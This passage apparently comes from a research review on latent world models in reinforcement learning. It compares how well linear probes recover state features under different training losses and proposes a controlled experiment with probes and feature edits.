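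Accurate probe readings do not guarantee good planning either. In the two-room task, LeWorldModel planned worse than PLDM and DINO-WM. Yet linear probes recovered the agent's position from its hidden states as well as from PLDM's (a correlation of 0.996 for both) and better than from DINO-WM's (0.824). Maes and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the dynamics model or the planning procedure, but also that SIGReg may leave the hidden states less well structured in such a simple task.

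### The comparison nobody has made

The studies of MuZero differ from those of IRIS, DIAMOND and LeWorldModel in tasks, networks and probes as well as training targets. To learn what value-only training leaves out, researchers would have to train the same network on the same tasks, changing only the loss, and apply the same probes. No published study found for this report does all of this, though several come close.

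Anand and colleagues varied the training objective, which is the right thing to vary, but they compared pictures by eye. *VPFlow* replaced a value loss with a state-prediction loss in one planner and measured success and prediction error, but did not probe for particular features. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used the same tasks and probes for DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel. Positions were mostly easy to recover. Velocities, which a model has to infer from several frames, were harder, especially for models trained on images. But the three models have different architectures, and none learns from value alone.

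Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, came closest to the right design by keeping LeWorldModel's architecture, data and planner and changing only the added losses. One version was also trained to predict the action connecting two successive hidden states and the action a demonstrator took on the way to a goal. After one pass through the training data, it succeeded 92.7% of the time in Push-T, compared with 49.3% for the original LeWorldModel. Probe scores differed by at most 0.03 among the versions that had not collapsed.

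The new losses hardly changed what a linear probe could read, but they did change the distances between hidden states, which this planner uses to score its plans. Across 64 random plans from the same starting point, the average rank correlation between the model's scores and the real outcomes rose from 0.28 to 0.41. The team trained each version only once and did not test any version without the state-prediction loss. They also tried adding reward and value predictions, but the targets used the wrong coordinates, so that result does not show what correct value training would do.

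These studies suggest how to make the missing comparison informative. Researchers would train a value-only model, a state-predicting model and a model with both losses on the same recordings, because agents that collect their own data would see different situations. They would then freeze the models and train new linear and nonlinear probes on each model's hidden states. They would use some probes to test for features that affect reward, such as a ghost, and others to test for features that do not, such as the colour of a wall.

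The probes would have to cover imagined states at every step of the rollout. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed why by planning with a perfect simulator and then adding noise to its transitions. Probes of the current state still scored 1, because the noise didn't affect that state, but the agent's reward fell as the noise increased.

Finally, the researchers would edit the features the probes had found, with random edits as a control, and record the effects on the predicted values and the agent's choices. If value-only training works as the theory allows, edits to the ghost should change the agent's plans, and the wall colour should be either unreadable or readable with no effect on them. If the ghost is missing as well, as the character seemed to be in *Chaser*, the model has lost something it needed.
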